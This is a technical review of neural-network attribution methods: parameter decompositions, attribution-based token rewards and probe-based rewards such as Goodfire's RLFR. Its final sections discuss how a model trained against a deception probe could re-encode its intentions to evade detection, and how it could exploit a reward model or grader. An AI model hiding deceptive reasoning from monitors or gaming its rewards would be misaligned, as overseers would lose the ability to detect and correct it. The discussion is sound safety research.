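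In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had learned to approximate 100 functions, each equal to x + max(0, x) for a different input. The network had too few neurons to reserve one for each function, but APD still found a component for each. When the researchers removed half the components at random but kept those for the active inputs, the error usually rose only slightly. It rose much more when they removed the relevant components too. Some components also helped compute a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

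These results took a lot of tuning, and the number of components to keep, k, was especially hard to set. In the 100-function network, each input is active 1% of the time, so an example needs one function on average. Braun and colleagues set k to an average of 1.28 components per example, so that examples with several active inputs would get enough. Most batches then had more components than they needed, and APD divided some functions among several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this problem, but more components then handled two functions each. On another network, whose weights the researchers had set by hand, small changes in the settings produced very different results. They describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked from many runs.

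They suspect that first-order scores are one reason for this sensitivity and mention that such scores fail when attention saturates, but none of the toy networks has attention. An inaccurate score does no harm if it leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, the squeezing networks use each weight twice, so the score is roughly double the real effect for every component. ReLU units could cause worse errors. If a component lowers a unit's input from 1 to −1, the unit outputs 0 and its gradient is 0, although removing the component would switch the unit back on. Comparing the scores with real ablations would show how often the scores select the wrong components.

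### Learned importance and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient scores and the fixed k. Its method, SPD, represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each a column times a row. Subcomponents take far less memory than components that each have as many parameters as the whole network.

For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and 1 means that the output needs all of it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask

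m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is uniform between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore uniform between g and 1. With g = 0.95, for example, training removes at most 5% of the subcomponent. The loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ · L_masked + β₂ · L_layerwise + β₃ · Σ g^p

L_masked is the difference between the original output and the output with all the subcomponents masked. L_layerwise is the same difference with one layer masked at a time, which makes it less noisy. The last term penalises importance, since otherwise the method could mark every subcomponent as essential.

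Random combinations matter, for example, when two subcomponents are redundant. Let their masks be a and b, and the output be the OR function, a + b − ab. When both subcomponents are intact (a = b = 1), both gradient scores are 0, so ranking by gradient score would put both last.

Random masking shows that the output needs at least one of the two components. If the predicted importance of both is 0, their masks vary independently between 0 and 1, and the average squared error is 1/9. The table also includes a penalty of 0.01 times each importance.

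| Importance of a and b | Average squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Training should therefore settle near an importance of 1 for one subcomponent and 0 for the other. Those values are enough to reproduce the output, but the network may still use the second subcomponent. If the two are in different layers, L_layerwise doesn't detect the redundancy because it always leaves one of them intact, so the method also needs L_masked.

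Partial ablations also detect effects that cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would miss their effects. Applying independent random masks instead gives an average squared error of 1/6.

Braun and colleagues had already described how such cancellation could produce a false decomposition. One could invent components that each reproduce the network's behaviour on some task by unrelated means, then add a last component equal to θ minus all the others. The components would sum exactly to θ, and each input would need only one of them. Removing part of the last component while keeping the others would show that the decomposition was false. They wanted APD to pass this kind of test, but used gradient scores because running the test exactly took too much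 compute. SPD tries a random sample of these partial removals at every training step.

### Improvements with several possible causes

SPD did better than APD on the same toy networks and needed less tuning. In the two squeezing networks, SPD's subcomponents were 99% and 101% of the correct size. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of these networks. In the smaller one, SPD correctly found five subcomponents for the inputs and two for the identity matrix, although it had 20 available for each matrix. APD failed on this version. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network that had learned 102 functions, while APD had struggled with networks with more than two layers.

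In the 100-function network, APD and SPD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs onwards differently. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together, which suggests that the whole matrix is a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to its choice of k. This is plausible because about 63% of examples have at least one active input and would need the shared component. Adding one component per active function brings the average to about 1.6 components per example, more than the 1.28 that k allowed.

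SPD's results still depend on its settings. If the penalty on importance is too low, a single function activates many subcomponents, and if it is too high, the shared output matrix breaks up and the importances fall well below 1. The results for the two- and three-layer networks also depended on the random starting point.

Bushnaq and colleagues list poor gradient scores as one of four likely reasons for APD's fragility, but they changed several things at once. The table gives the most likely cause of each improvement.

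| Improvement | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parts have the right size | SPD has no simplicity penalty, which shrinks the matrices it acts on | Not tested separately |
| Each part serves one function | Each part has rank one | APD with rank-one matrices also achieved this while still using gradient scores |
| The output matrix stays whole | SPD has no fixed k | Not tested separately |
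| Less tuning | SPD has no fixed k, trains every part on every input, has one penalty fewer and doesn't use gradient scores | Not tested separately |

Only the rank-one experiment isolates a change, and that change is to the rank of the components rather than the attribution scores. In the two-layer network, limiting APD's components to rank one in each layer stopped any single component from fully handling two functions. It also almost completely stopped APD from dividing a function among several components, even with k at 1.28. The experiments therefore don't show that any of the improvements came from dropping attribution scores. A direct test would keep SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its other losses but calculate the importances from gradients.

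Still, the example with redundant subcomponents gives a good theoretical reason to drop the scores, because random masks correct an error that gradient scores make there. It is unclear how much this error mattered in the toy networks.

### Masks chosen to do the most damage

Random masking can fail to reveal redundancy among many subcomponents. Suppose any one of ten is enough to produce an output of 1. If the predicted importance of all ten is 0, the average squared error under random masks is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.00002, because all ten masks are rarely close to 0 at once. With a penalty of 0.01 for marking one as important, the total loss is lower when all ten are marked unimportant. An adversary that sets every mask to 0 would raise the error to 1.

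*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) adds such an adversary. Its method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find the masks between g and 1 that change the network's output the most. It then trains the subcomponents and their predicted importances to withstand both those masks and random ones. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, and predicts importance with a larger network that takes activations from every layer as input.

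VPD decomposed 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the subcomponents replace its weights. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

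| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, unmasked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents contain much of what the model learned later. Random masks do less damage than removing these subcomponents completely, probably because the masks leave them at half strength on average.

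Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows as the adversary searches longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, where 0 means identical predictions. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents are therefore essential to the model's behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that they can combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of subcomponents explains one sentence and another set explains a second, the model should still handle both sentences when it runs with both sets. But demanding complete robustness could rule out good decompositions, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many parts that hardly matter. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the ablations someone might realistically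 perform, though they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few latents. They replaced all four of the model's feed-forward layers at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. VPD had a lower loss for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active weights.

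This comparison favours VPD because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer separately. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matched objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

Editing the model by hand provides evidence that doesn't depend on reconstruction. The researchers found a subcomponent that helps complete emoticons and changed its output direction to make the model predict the letter "o" after a colon. The edit worked, but a small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. With ten training examples, the add-on had fewer side effects on nearby text but more across the dataset. The researchers chose this example because few other subcomponents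 seemed to deal with emoticons.

### Attribution scores in the finished graphs

Although VPD's training doesn't use attribution scores to judge importance, Bushnaq and colleagues still use them to draw graphs of how subcomponents affect one another. The score for the connection from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is a subcomponent's activation and g its causal importance. They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so the score covers only the direct effect.

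They acknowledge that such a score reduces a possibly complicated interaction to one number, which may hold only for the current prompt. Saturated attention can make the score too low. The graph also omits the function connecting two subcomponents, so one can't use it to calculate the model's output without running the model. They therefore regard the graphs as a basic picture of how information flows and an incomplete explanation of what the model computes.

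The main example is the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The strongest connection to this prediction comes from a subcomponent in the last attention layer that seems to carry the information that a princess is female. Removing it changes the top prediction to "his". This ablation confirms that the subcomponent affects the prediction, but not that the scores along the rest of the path are accurate.

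The researchers decided which subcomponents belong in the graph by training a new set of importances for this one prediction. They trained once with random and adversarial masks and once with only the importances as masks. The table gives the resulting probability of "her".

| Subcomponents in the graph | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, trained with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
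| 6, trained without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two simple paths, one from "princess" and one from "lost", and they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. They match the strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly, so they identify important parts. But the adversarial result shows that the prediction also depends on subcomponents omitted from the small graph as removable, which even random masks would not have revealed.

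The difference in size between the two graphs exaggerates the effect of the adversary. The penalty on importance was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one, so training pushed much harder to leave subcomponents out of the small graph. Training both with the same penalty would show how many of the large graph's 144 extra subcomponents are due to the masks.

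## Attribution scores as rewards for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but reinforcement learning usually gives it a single reward for the finished answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If a 300-word answer scores badly because of one wrong sentence, training makes all 300 words less likely. The model can still learn which words lowered the score, but only by averaging over many answers. Attribution could speed this up by dividing the reward among the tokens according to how much each contributed to it.

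The scores in these methods explain the reward model, whose weights stay fixed while the language model learns. The language model can therefore change its rewards only by writing different text, whereas an image classifier that trains on its own attribution map can change the map by adjusting its own weights.

### Attention weights and Shapley values

In 2024, Alex Chan and co-authors proposed the version that needs the least computation. Their attention-based credit divides the reward among tokens in proportion to the attention each receives in the reward model's last layer. It needs no extra runs of the reward model, which computes these weights anyway. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object that nothing guarantees that attention measures contribution, and that the last layer leaves out the processing in earlier ones. Attention weights are also never negative, so the method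 cannot penalise a phrase like "disturbing to sit through" when the goal is a positive film review. In their example, much of the credit went to the final full stop.

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) uses Shapley values instead. It splits the answer into tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on the answer's length, and runs the reward model with some of these units replaced by blank spaces. Each time the language model completes a unit, it receives a fraction α of that unit's Shapley value. At the end, it receives a fraction 1 − α of the whole reward.

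Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with a single final reward and with attention-based credit. An AI judge preferred SCAR's summaries of Reddit posts to those from the single final reward in 61.2% of cases, and to those from attention-based credit in 60.3%. For answers to users' instructions, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. As a control, they also spread the reward evenly over all the tokens. On the summaries, the average score from the reward model was 1.60 with a single final reward, 1.68 with even spreading and 4.35 with SCAR. On the instructions, even spreading lowered the score from 6.93 to 6.17, while SCAR raised it to 7.31. The gains therefore depended on which words received the reward, not just on giving it earlier.

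SCAR needs a reward model that can score text with gaps in it, which a program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can't do. The many extra runs of the reward model also take time. SCAR gained less reward per hour of computing than attention-based credit when each token was a separate unit, but more when the units were phrases.

### Does dividing the reward change the best policy?

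In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim that dividing the reward among tokens according to additive attribution scores, such as those from SHAP or LIME, does not change the best policy, where a policy is the model's rule for choosing the next token. Cao and colleagues state a similar theorem for SCAR. If the claim is true, bad scores could slow training but not change its goal.

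Koo and colleagues base their proof on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. Let Φ be any function of the current state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. Adding Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at every step does not change the best policy if Φ has a fixed value at the end, because the additions cancel except for the first and last values of Φ. Koo and colleagues define Φ as a weighted sum of the scores of the tokens written so far.

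These scores cause trouble because they depend on the finished answer. The word "not" raises the score of "not bad" and lowers the score of "not good", so Φ has no definite value right after the model writes "not". Φ also has no fixed value at the end of the answer, where the scores add up to the reward, apart from a constant.

A simpler argument supports part of the claim. In practice, Koo and colleagues turn the scores into positive shares with the softmax function, so that they add up to 1, and multiply each share by the reward r:

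reward for token t = w₁ · shareₜ · r, plus w₂ · r at the last token, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The total is r for every answer, so the same policy still has the highest expected total. Random shares would also preserve the total, so this result does not depend on using SHAP or LIME.

The shares can also assign credit to the wrong tokens. Suppose a two-token answer has a reward of −2, and its tokens score +1 and −3. The softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.98 and 0.02. Multiplying the shares by −2 gives the helpful token a reward of −1.96 and the harmful one −0.04.

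Preserving the total doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, either. Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both train with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that judges a token by the rewards that arrive with it or after it. PPO can ignore earlier rewards only if later choices can't affect them. Attribution breaks this condition, because the credit for an early phrase depends on what follows. Suppose a model has written phrase A and can finish with B or C:

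| Answer | Whole answer | A alone | Second phrase alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ for A, ½ for B |
| A, then C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 for A, 0.8 for C |

B gives the better answer, but it needs A, so the two share the credit. Choosing B gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and choosing C gives 0.8, so PPO moves the model towards C. The softmax shares also favour C, by 0.55 to 0.50. Giving part of the reward at the end helps. With SCAR's formula, B's reward is 1 − 0.5α and C's is still 0.8, so the model learns to prefer B if α is below 0.4.

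The claim is therefore true of the total reward but not of what a standard algorithm learns from it, because the parts of an answer interact.

### Searching for the best mixture of scores

Koo and colleagues treat the scores as noisy and search for the best way to combine them. They use Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning settings that take a lot of computation to test, to choose weights for SHAP, LIME, attention and the undivided reward. In each of 25 trials, they train the language model briefly with one set of weights and record its average reward on held-out prompts. They then use the best weights for a full training run. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that an AI judge preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning, for two sets of training conversations.

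| Reward | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Divided by attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| Divided by SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Divided by LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, weights from the search | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, weights from the search | 51.0 | 59.6 |

The mixture of SHAP and LIME did well on both datasets, but SHAP alone did worse than an undivided reward on UltraFeedback. Adding attention to the mixture made it worse on both datasets, although a perfect search could have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues suspect that 25 trials were too few to tune so many weights. They did not test dividing the reward at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the scores.

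They also estimate the Shapley values with Owen values, a method that groups the tokens and mostly adds or removes whole groups. They say the two kinds of value are provably the same, but the values can differ. Suppose any two of three phrases earn the full reward and one alone earns nothing. Each phrase then has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the method groups the first two phrases, the Owen values are ½, ½ and 0, because that pair earns the full reward without the third. SCAR also uses Owen values, but Cao and colleagues correctly call them an approximation.

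### Token weights from a reward for each step

For mathematics, one can train a process reward model to judge each step of a solution instead of the whole, but a step can still contain a hundred tokens. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the credit for each step among its tokens with a method called Process-to-Token (P2T).

P2T defines a token's score as the change in the step's reward when a null token replaces it:

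Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

Here E is the list of vectors that encode the text up to the end of the step, eᵢ is the vector for token i, and e₀ is the vector for the null token. This is an ablation with the null token as the baseline. To avoid running the reward model once per token, Wu and colleagues use the first-order estimate:

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(E) · (eᵢ − e₀), with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ

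P2T then drops the signs and divides by the total to get weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ |Iⱼ|, summed over the tokens in the step

The reward for token i is

Rᵢ = R(1 + η · wᵢ)

where R is the reward for the step and η, normally 0.5, controls how much the weights matter. Suppose a step has a reward of 1 and its four tokens have scores of 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the rewards are 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. If the step's reward were −1, the first token would get the heaviest penalty, −1.3.

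P2T adds these rewards to the usual training signal from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares each answer's outcome with the average for the group:

signal for token i = (outcome − group average) / group standard deviation + Rᵢ

The outcome signal is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Because P2T adds the step's reward to this signal for every token, it also changes the goal of training. It favours steps that the process reward model scores highly, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

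### Gains from the token weights

The October 2026 version of the paper separates the effects of the step rewards and the token weights for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 27.3 |
| Outcome only | – | 48.0 |
| Outcome and step | – | 50.6 |
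| Outcome, step and token weights | padding token | 53.8 |
| The same, with signed scores | padding token | 52.6 |
| Outcome, step and token weights | average of all token vectors | 52.5 |
| Outcome, step and token weights | vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Outcome, step and token weights | end-of-turn token | 50.3 |

The step rewards added 2.6 points, and the token weights added another 3.2. Wu and colleagues report larger gains over outcome-only training for some other models, such as a rise from 26.4% to 35.8% for a small Llama model, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the process reward model.

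The gain is surprisingly large given how little the weights change the rewards. In a step of 100 tokens with equal scores, each token would get a reward of 1.005 instead of 1. Even if one token gets all the weight, its reward is only 1.5. Either only a few tokens in each step matter and the scores identify them, or uneven rewards help for some other reason. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each step would distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report no such test. This control matters because random maps had done as well as human ones for the image models HINT and SCR.

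The result with signed scores also raises doubts about whether the scores accurately measure each token's contribution. If they did, keeping the signs should help, because dropping them gives a token that lowers the reward of a good step the same bonus as one that raises it equally. But keeping the signs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative parts don't balance within a step. Alternatively, the scores may be better at identifying which tokens affect the reward than whether those tokens raise or lower it.

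The choice of null token made a difference of 3.5 points, more than the whole gain from the token weights. With the end-of-turn token, accuracy was slightly lower than with no token weights. Wu and colleagues explain that this token signals a completed response, which is directly relevant to what the reward model scores, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. The padding token almost never appears inside a solution and is more neutral. They compared the null tokens on the same seven problem sets they used for the main result, so 53.8% may be slightly too high. They also give no margin of error for these averages.

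Wu and colleagues never compare the first-order estimate with the effect of actually replacing tokens. This comparison would be feasible, since 100 steps of 100 tokens each would take about 10,000 runs of a reward model with 7 billion weights. It matters because such estimates can miss important parts when attention saturates. Saturation at the reward model's final output doesn't harm P2T. If that output lies on a flat part of an S-shaped curve, every gradient shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are divided by their total. Flat regions deeper in the network affect some tokens more than others, so their effect doesn't cancel.

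### Two tokens that state the same step

Even exact replacement can give the wrong weights when a solution repeats itself. Suppose two tokens in a correct step state the same valid result, and either is enough for the reward model. Both score 0, like the inputs of OR, because replacing one leaves the other in place. A filler word in the same step scores 0.01 because replacing it makes the sentence slightly less fluent.

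| Token | Score | Weight | Reward with R = 1 and η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement of the result | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second statement of the result | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler word | 0.01 | 1 | 1.5 |

Dividing by the total gives the filler the whole bonus even though its effect is negligible. If the step were wrong, the filler would get the largest penalty, −1.5, and the two tokens that state the mistake would each get −1.

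The constant 1 in the formula R(1 + η · wᵢ) limits the harm. Both statements still receive the full reward for the step, and no token's reward can exceed 1.5 times that amount. Without the constant, the rewards would be 0, 0 and 0.5, and the model would learn only to write filler. Wu and colleagues include the constant because they expect the scores to be noisy. Adding the outcome signal makes the error proportionally smaller. If the signal is 1 for this answer, the three tokens receive 2, 2 and 2.5.

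Shapley values would handle this case better. If the two statements together are worth 0.99, each gets a Shapley value of 0.495 and the filler gets 0.01, so the rewards are about 1.25, 1.25 and 1.005. But calculating them takes many more runs of the reward model, which P2T was designed to avoid.

### Rewards from a model's internal features

Some rewards come from a language model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read these activations and estimate whether a concept is present. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Goodfire use probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

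Checking facts is expensive. It took Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the claims that Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT made in long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels and then used the probes in place of Gemini:

1. One probe finds the spans of text that make factual claims.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is false.
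3. If it flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections.

The reward is the grade multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model gives in words. According to the paper, the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole 360-step run.

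The complete system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes. Training made the model itself hallucinate 10% less. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 points came from repairing the flagged claims. When the untrained model had the probes and could insert its own corrections, its overall reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved without inserting corrections.

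The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve its 10% simply by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original's, although it lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and 42% of the ones they caught were neither properly corrected nor retracted. Gemini graded the results with much the same procedure that had produced the probes' training labels, so the model could in principle have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand to guard against this.

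During training, the reward probes are applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't increase its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score wrongly, just as a model can learn to exploit an ordinary reward model. The two are not very different, since a typical reward model is itself a language model with a simple readout on its last layer.

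Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. They had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best. The chosen responses succeeded about equally often whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked responses usefully, though it comes from a single training run.

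### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

RLFR has drawn attention to an older disagreement about whether to use interpretability tools in training at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's output, because they need the tools to detect when the model is misbehaving.

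Training against a probe could make the probe useless. Suppose a model represents an intention to deceive as activity along one direction in its activations, and a probe measures activity along that direction. If training penalises the probe's output, the model could stop deceiving, or it could move the information to another direction and adjust its later layers to use it there. In the second case, the model would behave as before, but the probe would no longer detect the intention. Similarly, guiding top-layer attention in text classifiers improved the attention scores but barely changed an independent attribution score.

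In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath accepts part of this objection, agreeing that a model trained by passing gradients through a probe will learn to fool it. But he argues that fairly simple changes can prevent this, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. He also warns against giving up on a technique before anyone has tested it.

The essay also describes a more ambitious use of attribution, which is to separate the different things a model learns from the same text. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate learns both the arithmetic and the style. Goodfire multiplies the activation of each sparse-autoencoder latent by the gradient along that latent's direction, and averages the result over the text. This is a version of gradient times input. The scores show which latents training on the text would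 strengthen, including irrelevant ones such as a latent for encouraging language, and a developer could then choose which changes to keep. McGrath reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the style. He says that other algorithms, which follow the principle of "not fighting backprop", avoid the problem, but the essay doesn't describe them in detail.

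McGrath proposes using some tools for training and others for testing, so that the tests remain independent. Training needs fast tools, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He acknowledges that the separation may be incomplete, because many tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information. A model that learned to evade one tool might evade others too.

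Byrnes agrees with the objection for straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough that none of a model's thoughts can be hidden from them. But he thinks a different design could avoid the problem. He believes the human brain rewards compassion partly by reading a person's beliefs, since people can feel compassion for a friend they know is suffering, even when the friend is far away. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants, while experience continues to train the beliefs that the reward system reads, so there is no direct pressure on those beliefs to become unreadable.

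In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes wrote that the design can still reinforce existing ways to hide, although it does not directly create new ones. If a system already has two ways to deceive and only one sets off the detector, it avoids the penalty whenever it happens to use the other, so training makes that choice more common. Byrnes considers the design worth studying and leaves open whether it will work.

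RLFR's frozen copy has the same limitation. If the model in training happens to write a false correction that the probe scores highly, the model will learn to write more corrections like that one.

On another view, the danger depends on how easily a model can move the relevant information somewhere the tool can't read. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. If the model needs a feature in its present form for many other tasks, changing the model's behaviour may be easier than re-encoding the feature. If training otherwise strongly favours the behaviour and the model has many equally good ways to represent the feature, a simple probe will probably fail. Retraining the probe regularly might catch a feature that has moved, but it would also reward the model for using representations that no simple probe can read.

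Goodfire sees RLFR as evidence that changing behaviour is much easier than changing representations. But the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so changing representations could not by itself raise the reward, and the experiment could not show which was easier. Repeating the training with probes on the model's own activations would test this directly. If those probes failed while probes on a frozen copy kept working, freezing would explain why the latter kept working.

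### What carries over from probes to attribution scores

A probe's output is not an attribution score, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the network's output. For example, a probe could detect that a model represents a claim as false, even if the model doesn't use this information when it decides what to write and removing it would not change the text. Prasad and colleagues likewise say that only interventions can show that a model uses the information a probe finds.

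The re-encoding argument applies to both, and so does the remedy of freezing the network, which SCAR, P2T and the method of Koo and colleagues all use. But freezing the network doesn't guarantee accurate scores. P2T's frozen reward model would still give the filler word more reward than the two tokens that state the result.

That error has no direct counterpart in a probe. A probe doesn't measure what happens when one token is missing, so it needs no null token, and repeating a fact need not lower its output. Its mistakes are more likely to come from wrong labels or from text unlike its training examples. The success of RLFR's probes is little evidence about whether an attribution map would stay accurate if a model trained on its own map, because RLFR was designed to avoid that situation.
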